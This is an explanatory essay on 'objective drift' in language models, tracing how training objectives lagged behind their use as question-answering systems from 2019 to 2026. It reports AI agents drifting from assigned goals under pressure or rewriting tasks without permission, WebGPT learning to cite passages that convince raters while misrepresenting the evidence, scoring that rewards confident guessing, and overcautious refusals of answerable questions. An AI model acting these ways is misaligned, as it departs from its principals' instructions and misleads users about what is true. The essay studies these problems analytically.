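# Objective drift in language models turned from imitating text to answering questions

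## Text prediction, tuning and calibration

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first trained such models only to predict text. People now ask them questions, about drug doses or tax rules for example, and take the replies as information. This change created two mismatches. First, people began using the models to answer questions while developers still trained them only to predict text. Developers then trained them to answer questions, but towards answers that human raters and automatic graders score highly, which are not always true. Objective drift here means the resulting gap between what a model's training optimises and what its users need.

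### Predicting the next token

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.08 for "this", 0.05 for "chocolate" and almost nothing for "therefore". The writer's next word was "chocolate", so the loss is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05, about 3.0. If the model had given "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, the loss would have been 0.69, and at a probability of 1 it would have been zero. Training adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this token by token over a very large body of text.

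For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the log loss is the average over all positions:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, given the tokens before it. The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. We call minimizing it the imitation objective, and we call a model trained only on this objective a base model.

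Nothing in the formula refers to the world outside the text. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, set out what minimising it amounts to. Let P be the distribution of the training text and p the model's distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, is

D(P ‖ p) = E[log P(x)] − E[log p(x)]

where E is the average over texts x from the training distribution. The first term depends only on the text, so training cannot touch it. The second, with its minus sign, is the log loss of whole texts. Lowering the loss therefore brings the model's distribution closer to that of the text, and the lowest possible loss belongs to a model that gives each continuation exactly the frequency with which people wrote it.

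*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) noted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would repeat common misconceptions, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the passages on what follows a broken mirror mention the bad luck and 30% mention only broken glass. A model that gives these continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, because breaking a mirror doesn't really bring bad luck, has an average loss of 2.11. Further training would push the second model towards the first, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, whatever those are.

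The imitation objective measures how well a model predicts text, not whether the text is true, but it does not favour falsehood. Most people who write down the capital of France get it right, so a model that confused Paris with Lyon would predict encyclopaedias badly. Good prediction requires a great deal of information about the world, including which sorts of writer tend to be right. Falsehoods in the training text do not account for every error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a base model fitted to entirely error-free text should still be expected to produce some errors.

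Imitating text was still the first stage of training language models at the end of 2026, although developers had added much to the training by then. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, described modern AI methods as mostly harnessing what comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models along with that argument. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this figure had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the fall shows that the models got better at predicting code. It doesn't directly measure how often the finished models answer questions correctly.

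### Example answers and human preferences

A base model that receives a question may answer it, or may continue with more questions, as if completing an exam paper. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper in which OpenAI presented its InstructGPT models, called the language modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

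Developers usually start correcting objective drift with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write or select good replies to a range of prompts and the model trains on them. The model is still imitating text, but only a small, chosen body of it. Chaudhari and colleagues call the approach behaviourist because a model can learn to copy good summaries without anyone having defined what makes a summary good.

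Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and a person marks which is better. From many such choices a separate network, the reward model, learns to give any answer a numerical score. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, ties scores to choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A leads by one point, the formula predicts that a rater will pick it about 73% of the time. A reinforcement learning algorithm then alters the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. The result of these steps is a tuned model, the kind that the public meets.

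Chaudhari and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback assumes that a numerical reward can express what the user wants and that a neural network can learn that reward from the feedback. On questions of fact, there is also the problem that an answer's truth affects its score only to the extent that raters notice it and prefer it. If two answers confidently give different dates for a battle, a rater who cannot check the date has no reason to prefer the correct one.

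Since 2025 much of the attention has gone to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as running a program against tests, replaces the rater. According to Raschka, pretraining (the imitation stage) supplies the knowledge and the later stages give the model access to it. An automatic check ties reward to correctness where one can be built, but it does not necessarily reward a model for admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point more on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that most of the leading tests of language models are scored this way.

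### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured this at the AI company Anthropic by showing models questions with lettered options and recording the probability they assigned to each letter. A model can also state its confidence in words or as a percentage, but this verbalised confidence need not match the probability it assigns to the answer.

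The lettered options matter because in free text a model has to divide its probability among different ways of saying the same thing, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A low probability for one phrasing may therefore reflect doubt about the wording rather than the fact. Users need calibrated claims, but the log loss favours calibrated probabilities for tokens.

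Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the comparison into one number. Sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.00 |

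The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.00 = 0.06. The model is overconfident in its nearly certain predictions and perfectly calibrated in its doubtful ones. Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups with equal numbers of predictions, so each group had the same weight. The choice of groups affects the result because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group cancel out.

A model can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. If it gives every answer 30% confidence and gets 30 out of 100 right, its ECE is zero. An accurate model can also be poorly calibrated. If it gets 95 out of 100 right but gives each answer only 60% confidence, its ECE is 0.35. Kadavath and colleagues compared accuracy and calibration on BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests for language models, and found no noticeable correlation between the two across tasks.

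A model can also be well calibrated without its confidence helping users tell right answers from wrong ones. The model in the table got 72% of its answers right. If it had given every answer 72% confidence, its ECE would have been zero, but users couldn't have told which answers to check. Researchers therefore often report a measure of discrimination too, commonly the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The model in the table scores about 0.62. With 72% confidence on every answer, it would score 0.5, the same as guessing.

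### Truthfulness and honesty

Truthfulness is saying what is true, and honesty is saying what one's own information supports. Evans and colleagues define both formally, using belief instead of information. For every statement S, a truthful system states S only if S is true, and an honest system states S only if it believes S. An honest system whose beliefs are all true is therefore also truthful. A system that never says anything meets both definitions, so neither is much use unless the system must also be informative.

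Honesty and truthfulness can differ in ordinary cases. A model whose training text ends before an election may honestly but wrongly name the previous office-holder. A model with no information about somebody's birthday may guess the right date, but presenting that guess as fact is not honest. Evans and colleagues prefer to set standards for truthfulness, partly because it is hard to establish what a language model believes, or whether it believes anything. They also argue that if only honesty is checked, training could favour a system that comes to believe a falsehood when stating it is advantageous.

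Kadavath and colleagues use "honesty" as an umbrella term that covers truthfulness, calibration and several other things. In the narrower sense used here, calibration is the part of honesty that outsiders can most easily measure, because they need only a record of confidence and outcomes. If a model's answer expresses 90% confidence when its own probabilities support 60%, the stated confidence misrepresents the model's information even if the answer is right.

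Neither standard applies well to a base model that is only predicting text. A model that continues a horoscope with a prediction about Tuesday has predicted the text well without claiming anything, but it would be making a claim if it gave the same words in answer to a question.

### What objective drift means, and what it does not

Objective drift is the gap that opens when a model's use changes and its training objective either stays the same or changes to a proxy for what the new use needs. The term is not established in this sense. The nearest in the literature is "objective mismatch", which Chaudhari and colleagues use for the difference between capturing the statistics of language in training and serving a user's goals afterwards. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) applies the same phrase within RLHF, where the reward model, the language model trained against it and the evaluation tests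 can all diverge from one another. While "mismatch" describes a gap at one moment, "drift" also covers how the gap changes over time, including the possibility that retraining closes one gap and opens another. The word is imperfect because in the earlier phase the use changes while the objective stays the same.

The term "objective drift" also has a competing meaning. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents (models that act through software tools), lists "Objective Drift" as the risk that an agent rewrites or expands its assigned task without permission. This family of problems is more often called goal drift. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) want militaries to keep monitoring for goal drift after a system enters service.

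Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift by having agents manage a simulated stock portfolio. An agent might be told to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held, while facing pressure from emails and news articles to seek profit. If it put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2. All four models drifted somewhat, though the best kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that more recent agents resist such pressure well, but often drift when they take over from a weaker agent that has already drifted. The agents in these experiments departed from an instruction during a task, whereas a model can show objective drift from the first question, by doing exactly what its training optimised and still failing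 the person asking.

"Language drift" is a separate concept, which *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) defines as the divergence between a model's output and human language. A model that repeats popular superstitions in natural prose could therefore show very little language drift.

Distribution shift, an older idea in machine learning, means that a model is given data unlike its training data. Kadavath and colleagues, for example, trained models to predict which trivia questions they could answer, then tested them on arithmetic and programming. The predictions still helped to separate questions the models could answer from those they could not, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. The models were doing the same prediction task on new kinds of questions. The broken mirror question, by contrast, is familiar from the training text, and the model gets it wrong because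 it has fitted that text well. A wider range of training text may help with unfamiliar questions, but it will not correct a misconception that the additional text shares.

Function creep is the spread of a technology beyond its original purposes. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) defines it more exactly as a change in a data-processing system's proper work that transforms the system without anyone quite noticing, and is therefore open to dispute. He notes that people use the term as a criticism. According to an AI Now Institute essay on function creep in algorithmic systems, new functions arise as a system changes, whether or not its designers planned them, and its possible purposes can extend beyond what the algorithm itself does. The move from continuing text to answering questions could fairly be called function creep. But the term concerns only how a system is used, and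 can apply even to an untrained system such as a database. Showing objective drift also requires establishing what the model's training optimised before and after its use changed.

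## The documentary record of the change of use, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 developers asked language models factual questions as a laboratory test. By 2026 they were offering the models' answers to the public alongside search results or instead of them. Developers may have set out to build answer engines, systems that reply to a question with a composed answer instead of a list of documents. Or the public may have begun using a writing and conversation tool as a source of facts, and developers followed. The order of events helps to distinguish these explanations. Developers' papers should describe the new use before people took it up if developers chose the change, while the plans and products should come afterwards if users did.

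### Questions as a test of prediction

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a base model trained on 8 million web pages, in February 2019. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues studied how many tasks a model learns just by predicting text, and used factual questions to test what information it had stored. They showed the model a few example questions with short answers, then a new question from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. A reply counted as right only if it matched the reference answer exactly. GPT-2 got 4.1% right. Giving the most common answer to each type of question (who, what, where) would have scored 1%. Retrieval systems, which fetch documents and then answer from them, scored between 30 and 50%.

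Radford and colleagues also described GPT-2's probabilities as well calibrated. On the 1% of questions where the model was most confident, it got 63.1% right. They printed its 30 most confident answers, which had an average probability of 59%. Of these, 22 (73%) were right, so the model was somewhat underconfident on this small sample. The model gave Charles Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species* with a probability of 83%, and California as the largest American state with a probability of 59%.

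The researchers considered GPT-2 "far from use-able" in practice. In the launch post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI foresaw writing assistants, better dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition. It did not mention looking up facts, though a dialogue agent might well answer questions. The dangers it listed were all deliberate misuses: misleading news, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam. Because of these dangers, it held back the full model and released larger versions in stages. OpenAI also reported that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, but treated this as a weakness for researchers to explore, not as a risk to readers who might believe the model. There was no product yet. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm the month after the post, and Microsoft invested a billion dollars in it that July.

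Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) took the idea of stored facts more literally. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* compared language models with databases that hold facts as linked entries, such as "Dante, born in, Florence". Filling such a database from text takes a chain of programs, some of which need hand-labelled examples, and their errors accumulate. A language model is trained on the text directly, without these steps. The researchers turned each fact into a sentence with a gap ("Dante was born in ___") and checked whether the model ranked the right word first. The larger version of BERT did best. Google had trained it to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, a task closely related to next-token prediction.

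BERT ranked the right word first for 32.3% of a large set of facts from Wikidata, a public database. A program that extracted facts from text scored 33.8% when given Wikipedia sentences selected because they stated those facts. BERT scored 74.5% where each subject has one answer and each answer one subject, as with capitals, but only 24.3% where many subjects share many answers. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might simply have learned which words tend to appear together. It was right more often when the answer was a common word in its training text, but the frequency of the subject made no such difference. When asked where Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born, it gave Rome almost the same probability as Florence, the correct answer, but ranked Rome first. Petroni and colleagues still thought that models trained on ever more text "might become a viable alternative" to databases extracted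 from text. They mainly expected other software to use these facts, rather than a person with a question.

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020), Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer at Google took T5, a model that had learned mainly by filling gaps in text, and trained it further on questions and answers without any documents. They called the task closed-book question answering, after the type of exam. Their largest model scored 42.8% on one set of web queries, just above the best retrieval system's 42.4%. Exact matching also undercounted its correct answers. When they checked 150 answers marked wrong on Natural Questions, only 62% were actually wrong, and one of the others named the Kennedy Space Center launch complex where the answer key had "Florida".

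Answering without documents saved computation and memory, which matters when answering questions on a large scale. Roberts and colleagues also acknowledged drawbacks. A retrieval system gives some indication of where its answer came from, while their model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". (A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact.) The training objective also did not guarantee that the model would learn any particular fact, and nobody could reliably update or delete a fact afterwards.

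OpenAI's GPT-3 followed within months. It was over a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and, unlike T5, could answer questions using only examples in the prompt, without further training on question answering.

| Model | Preparation | Right on Natural Questions | Retrieval system for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Examples in the prompt | 4.1% | 30 to 50% |
| T5 (2020) | Further training on questions and answers | 35.2% | 41.5% |
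| GPT-3 (2020) | 64 examples in the prompt | 29.9% | 44.5% |

On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the base model GPT-3 scored 71.2% without looking up any documents. A system that researchers had trained for the task, and that could look up documents, scored 68.0%. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through a programming interface. It offered the interface for almost any task in English and left customers to find the uses.

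### The proposal to replace the search index

In May 2021, Google researchers explicitly proposed the new use in *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021). They argued that people with a question would like to consult an expert but settle for a search engine. A search engine indexes the words in each document, then fetches and ranks candidates for a query, but the user still has to find the answer in the results. The researchers wanted a single model to do all of this. Training it on the documents would replace building the index, and generating a response would replace fetching and ranking. The model would combine information from many documents into one answer and cite its evidence, as a good Wikipedia article does.

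Metzler and colleagues did not think existing models could do the job, calling them "dilettantes" that lacked a true understanding of the world, were prone to hallucinating and could not point to supporting documents. They traced much of this to training on sequences of words, which leaves out who wrote a document and how much authority it has. Their remedy included new training that would tie words to documents, which would change the objective along with the use. They used "expert" to mean a system whose results matched a human expert's in quality, whether or not it understood anything. A footnote described the paper as a research proposal and not the roadmap for any Google product. The same month, though, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demonstrated LaMDA, a conversational language model, at the company's developer conference.

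Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) illustrated the risk in its response to the paper, with an example of a language model giving the wrong founding date for Stanford.

The fullest reply came from Chirag Shah and Emily Bender at the University of Washington. *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) objected to the paper, LaMDA and a third Google system on two grounds. The first was technical. Shah and Bender argued that a model trained to predict words from other words learns the form of language without its meaning, and that fluent text would make people trust it more without making it a trustworthy source. They also objected to the goal. People search to explore a subject, compare sources and work out what they need to ask, as well as to look things up, and a single composed answer hides the range of sources they would use for this. Shah and Bender called the promise "a technologist's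 dream" and found no evidence in the proposal that anyone had asked for such a system.

Bender gave the University of Washington (2022) an everyday example. A friend of hers needed a nurses' advice line, and the two of them waited on hold for a nurse who could not help because the friend had the wrong medical plan. A person might have asked about the plan first, and a page of links would have shown that there were several plans. Bender also told MIT Technology Review (2022) that it was "infantilizing" to assume that people get information by having an expert hand it to them.

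Part of the technical objection now looks wrong. Shah and Bender considered it a category error to expect arithmetic or reasoning about time from a language model, and thought a dialogue agent would need "science-fiction level advances" to handle the nurse query as a human specialist would. Tuned models now routinely do arithmetic and ask clarifying questions. The objection to the goal does not depend on how capable the models are, because a correct answer can still hide a disagreement among its sources. But neither paper measured what the public wanted. Shah and Bender expected Google to go ahead anyway, and asked that such systems at least disclose their limitations, sources and the economic forces behind their results.

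### Models trained to answer

Meanwhile, OpenAI was training a model specifically to answer questions. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages, and then had to write an answer from those quotes. It first learned to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. The researchers then collected some 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a reward model on most of them. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time.

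In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT, Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that systems giving long answers could become "one of the main ways people learn about the world". This is the company's clearest early statement of the new use, which it later popularised.

WebGPT's objective fitted that use much better than text prediction did, but it was still a proxy. Checking a technical claim from scratch is slow and takes expertise, so raters judged whether the quoted passages supported the answer. Nakano and colleagues pointed out that this rewards a model for picking passages that raters will find convincing, even if those passages misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They had also seen WebGPT accept the assumptions built into questions, and they warned that although it made fewer false statements than GPT-3, its citations made it look more authoritative, so people might rely on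 it too much.

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) at Google found a similar problem in conversation. In *LaMDA*, they trained models of up to 137 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to predict text and found that larger ones conversed better but improved much less in safety and groundedness. Groundedness was the share of responses making claims about the outside world that authoritative sources could support. To raise it, they had crowdworkers check the model's claims with a search tool, then trained the model to do the same. Groundedness improved but remained below human level.

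LaMDA's tuning also rewarded replies that raters found sensible, specific and interesting, none of which requires a reply to be true. The researchers went beyond sensibleness because a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" gets 70% on that measure, higher than some large dialogue models. Rewarding specificity was meant to prevent dull conversation, but it also gave less credit for admitting ignorance, since "I don't know" fits almost any question and would earn nothing for being specific. Thoppilan and colleagues tried LaMDA out in education and content recommendation, but did not propose it as a replacement for search.

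### Galactica and ChatGPT

Meta put Galactica online on 15 November 2022. Meta had trained the model on scientific papers and reference works, and promoted it as a way to summarise research, write encyclopaedia-style articles and solve equations. The website told people never to follow a language model's advice without checking it. Users soon posted fluent articles on absurd subjects, some with invented references, and VentureBeat also mentioned antisemitic output. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. Users judged Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge because Meta had promoted it as one, and the warning did little to change that.

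OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks later with a more modest description. OpenAI (2022) called it a free research preview, meant to gather feedback and help the company learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses. The launch post emphasised conversation, saying that ChatGPT could take follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge false premises and refuse inappropriate requests. But one example used a question of fact to advertise the improvement over InstructGPT, its sibling model. Asked about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015, InstructGPT accepted the premise and described an excited visitor, while ChatGPT replied that Columbus had died in 1506. OpenAI also warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". It said these were hard to fix because training had no source of truth, caution made the model decline questions it could answer,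 and the human trainers did not know what the model knew.

Despite the modest label, OpenAI was under commercial pressure. *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, a third-anniversary article excerpted by the news aggregator Briefly, reports that OpenAI told staff not to frame the release as a product launch. Some of them worried that the company was rushing out something unfinished, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped to beat a competitor to market and see how ordinary people would use the technology. More than a million people tried ChatGPT within days. A blog post republished by Communications of the ACM adds, from hearsay, that its makers were quite surprised. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said in an interview quoted by the Deccan Herald that the company was monitoring how people used and misused ChatGPT and adjusting it in response.

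Some users treated ChatGPT as a reference work from the start. Bender complained in a social media post that people were again getting excited about using language models, including Galactica and ChatGPT, to "access knowledge" in place of search engines. When someone replied with background on Google's search strategy, she pointed out that the proposals she and Shah had criticised came from Google, including from Pichai.

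### Answers in the search engines

Microsoft and Google both announced products within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft introduced Bing Chat, which used an OpenAI model to compose answers from Bing's search results. Microsoft cautioned that it could make mistakes and that users should check the facts. The company told investors that each additional percentage point of the search advertising market would be worth two billion dollars in revenue.

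Google had announced Bard, an experimental chatbot built on LaMDA, a day earlier. In a promotional demonstration, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken one in 2004. An ordinary search would have revealed the error. Reuters reported it on 8 February, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about 100 billion dollars in market value that day. Google opened Bard to the public in March, describing it as a complement to its search engine.

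People had to choose to use Bard, but in May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, composed answers placed above the links, to everyone in the United States who typed certain ordinary queries. Google promoted the feature by saying it would do the searching for you. Within days users were sharing an answer that recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza, which seemed to come from an old joke on Reddit. The model had repeated an unreliable source rather than invented a fact. Google responded by limiting the feature's use of satire and user-written content. A few months earlier, Memon and West (2024) had warned in *Search engines post-ChatGPT* that generated answers in search engines seem more credible than they should.

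OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT on 31 October 2024. In the launch post, it promised timely answers, with links, that people would previously have needed a search engine to get. OpenAI had left this use out of its list of uses for GPT-2, but stated it here, less than two years after ChatGPT's research preview.

Google followed with AI Mode, as an experiment in March 2025 and for all American users from that May. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a model from Google's Gemini family breaks the question into many related searches, runs them and writes one response with supporting links. The user can then ask follow-up questions. This provides much of what Metzler and colleagues wanted in 2021, a single cited answer drawn from many documents. But it keeps the index they hoped to abolish, and readers now reach it through a language model.

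In 2026 Google promoted AI Mode more heavily while also testing its removal. Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, reported that some AI Overviews had begun to open fully expanded on desktop, which revealed a follow-up question box that led into AI Mode and had previously been hidden behind a "Show more" button. At the start of November somebody spotted a version of Google Search without AI Mode. Steele (2026), in *Google spent months pushing AI mode*, linked this to disappointing advertising revenue from the feature, but could not tell whether Google was considering a return to plainer search or only withholding AI Mode from users who earned it no money. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again*, then reported a further test that removed both the AI Mode tab and the follow-up box.

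Google kept promoting AI search despite these tests. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* that on 12 November Google gave all AI Mode users a newer model and also used it for the hardest AI Overview questions. About a week later, Google made Gemini more prominent in desktop search despite complaints from users and employees (Dent, 2026, *Google's latest home page redesign makes Gemini even more prominent*). By the end of the month, a button on the home page let users switch between ordinary search and AI Mode. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*, compared the button to Pivot Search, which Yahoo had announced a few weeks earlier.

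Advertising helps to explain the hesitation. Google earns much of its money from advertisements next to links, and a composed answer gives people less reason to click on anything. Google therefore has a reason to limit composed answers, even as competition from ChatGPT pushes it to offer them. Neither pressure depends directly on whether the answers are true.

### Who changed the use?

The order of events rules out the simplest version of the claim that users made the change. Google researchers described a model-based answer engine in May 2021, and OpenAI had built one that browsed the web by that December, a year before the public got ChatGPT. Yet these papers do not show that either company had a settled plan to sell an answer engine. Metzler and colleagues expressly denied such a plan. Reports of surprise inside OpenAI are hearsay, but if they are right, they suggest that the company did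 not foresee how the public would respond to ChatGPT.

OpenAI had earlier evidence of what people wanted. When it sorted customer prompts for the 2022 InstructGPT paper, about 12% were open questions to be answered from the model's own knowledge, while 46% asked the model to write something. Some people who had been offered a general text generator therefore already wanted answers from it before ChatGPT, contrary to what Shah and Bender suspected, but they were software developers and their customers, who are a poor sample of the public.

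Users could also choose only from what developers had built. Few people would have kept consulting a base model, because it may not answer at all. OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT to reply, and had put it in a chat window suited to questions, before the public began asking them. In this case, the change in training came before the widespread change in use and made it possible.

The case for developers' choice is strongest from 2024 onwards. Someone who opens ChatGPT to ask about a medicine has chosen an answer engine, but someone who types the same words into Google and finds a composed answer above the links has not. The number of people who see AI Overviews is therefore weak evidence of how many wanted them. The complaints that Dent reported show that some people did not, but not how many. Letting people switch composed answers off easily, and counting how many do, would give better evidence. Google's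 new home page button is a partial test because it lets people choose between AI Mode and ordinary search, but the ordinary results can still include an AI Overview.

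## The safety assumptions that came with imitation

From 2019 to 2023, developers and their critics wrote a good deal about how language models might cause harm. Most of them had in mind a system that continued text, and this picture made some dangers look large and others small. Their writings contain at least six assumptions about safety:

1. Generated text is a sample, not an assertion, so nobody will rely on it.
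2. The main danger is deliberate misuse.
3. Larger imitators will be more truthful.
4. A model's probabilities report its uncertainty.
5. An imitator stays within the human range and has no aims of its own.
6. A person checks the output.

Nobody published such a list at the time, so the wording is a reconstruction. Some of the six assumptions closely resemble a published sentence, while others can only be inferred from what developers measured or built.

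### Samples that nobody would rely on

In its launch post for GPT-2, OpenAI called the model's output "samples" and described the model as chameleon-like because it adapted to the style and content of the prompt. A sample is one draw from a probability distribution. Another draw from the same prompt might contradict it, and neither would be a lie. In the model card, quoted by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI warned developers that such models "do not distinguish fact from fiction", so it did not support uses that required the text to be true.

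The prediction that people won't rely on the text is a reconstruction, and it is different from a warning not to rely on it. Evans and colleagues came closest to making this prediction in 2021, when they wrote that people did not trust AI-produced text to convey crucial information. But they were describing the situation at the time, and they expected it to change over the coming years and decades.

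Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed that the text was not an assertion but drew the opposite conclusion about readers. They argued that a model has no intention to communicate and, as Bender later argued with Shah, that it learns the forms of language without their meanings. They called it a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together pieces of language by probability. Readers, however, make sense of any text by building a partial picture of the writer's beliefs and intentions, even when there is no writer, so they supply part of the coherence they find. Fluent output will therefore seem to come from somebody accountable for it, although nobody is.

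Later evidence has weakened the part of this argument about models more than the part about readers. Researchers trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered the representation, the predicted moves changed to match. So training on forms alone can produce a model of what the forms describe, at least in a small and orderly world. The point about readers still holds, because people can trust fluent text too much whether or not the system that produced it understands anything.

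Even Bender and colleagues relied on the assumption once. They imagined users asking a model for "dangerous knowledge", such as advice on avoiding tax, and supposed these users would know the answers were synthetic and not credible, and would use them only as clues for better searches. The assumption fails if people know an answer came from a model but still act on it without checking, when a mistake would harm them.

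### Misuse and the staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI acted on the second assumption when it released GPT-2 in four steps over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that larger models wrote more coherent text and might be more useful to propagandists and spammers. OpenAI would therefore publish a small model and watch how people used it before deciding about the next one. Meanwhile, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the output was.

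| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI sorted possible abusers into three tiers: amateurs driven by ideology or curiosity, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones. It monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation. People there had discussed misusing GPT-2, but the discussion declined by mid-May, and those involved showed little technical understanding. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, which showed that misuse was possible. In its final release post, OpenAI still said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Solaiman and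 colleagues acknowledged that they could not easily observe the most skilled groups.

Calling misuse the "main" fear is an inference from where the effort went. OpenAI also studied bias, and its list of early applications included a medical question-answering system, which its developer presented as a proof of concept. But OpenAI's use of the credibility survey shows how much the fear of misuse shaped the release. It treated the small rise in credibility from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to publish the largest model, since a propagandist would gain little over the version already available. For the risk of readers believing false text by accident, the rise would have mattered less than the score itself, which was above six for every version in the survey.

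*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), written at DeepMind, gives priority to accidents that arise when designers reward one thing while hoping for another. A designer may want accurate text but train on web pages that contain errors, because a better dataset would be too expensive to collect and audit. Kenton and colleagues also foresaw that models' output would spread online, enter later training data and make later models more confident in it. Their account covers the training side of objective drift in some detail, but excludes undue trust and users' misunderstanding of the output.

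To refute the assumption, someone would have to show that ordinary use does more harm than deliberate abuse. The two are hard to compare because abusers hide what they do, and a person who believes a false answer may never learn it was false.

### Larger models and truth

In 2019 OpenAI expected performance on tasks such as question answering to improve with more computing power and data. Solaiman and colleagues likewise expected "higher output quality and accuracy". Neither text stated that models would become more truthful in general, so the step from better performance to general truthfulness is a reconstruction. It is a tempting one because GPT-3's share of correct answers on the Natural Questions benchmark was about seven times GPT-2's.

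*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gave the assumption some support. The researchers had Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters pick the more helpful, honest or harmless response in each of about 200 pairs. Larger models did somewhat better even without special prompting, and a long prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant strengthened the trend. The prompt also seemed to improve the largest models' results on TruthfulQA, a test designed so that larger models trained to imitate text would do worse. The benefit of size may therefore depend on the kind of text the prompt calls for.

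Askell and colleagues found it ironic that their models scored best on honesty, because the same models made things up in conversation. They also pointed out that whether a response is honest depends on what the system giving it knows, which the test did not take into account.

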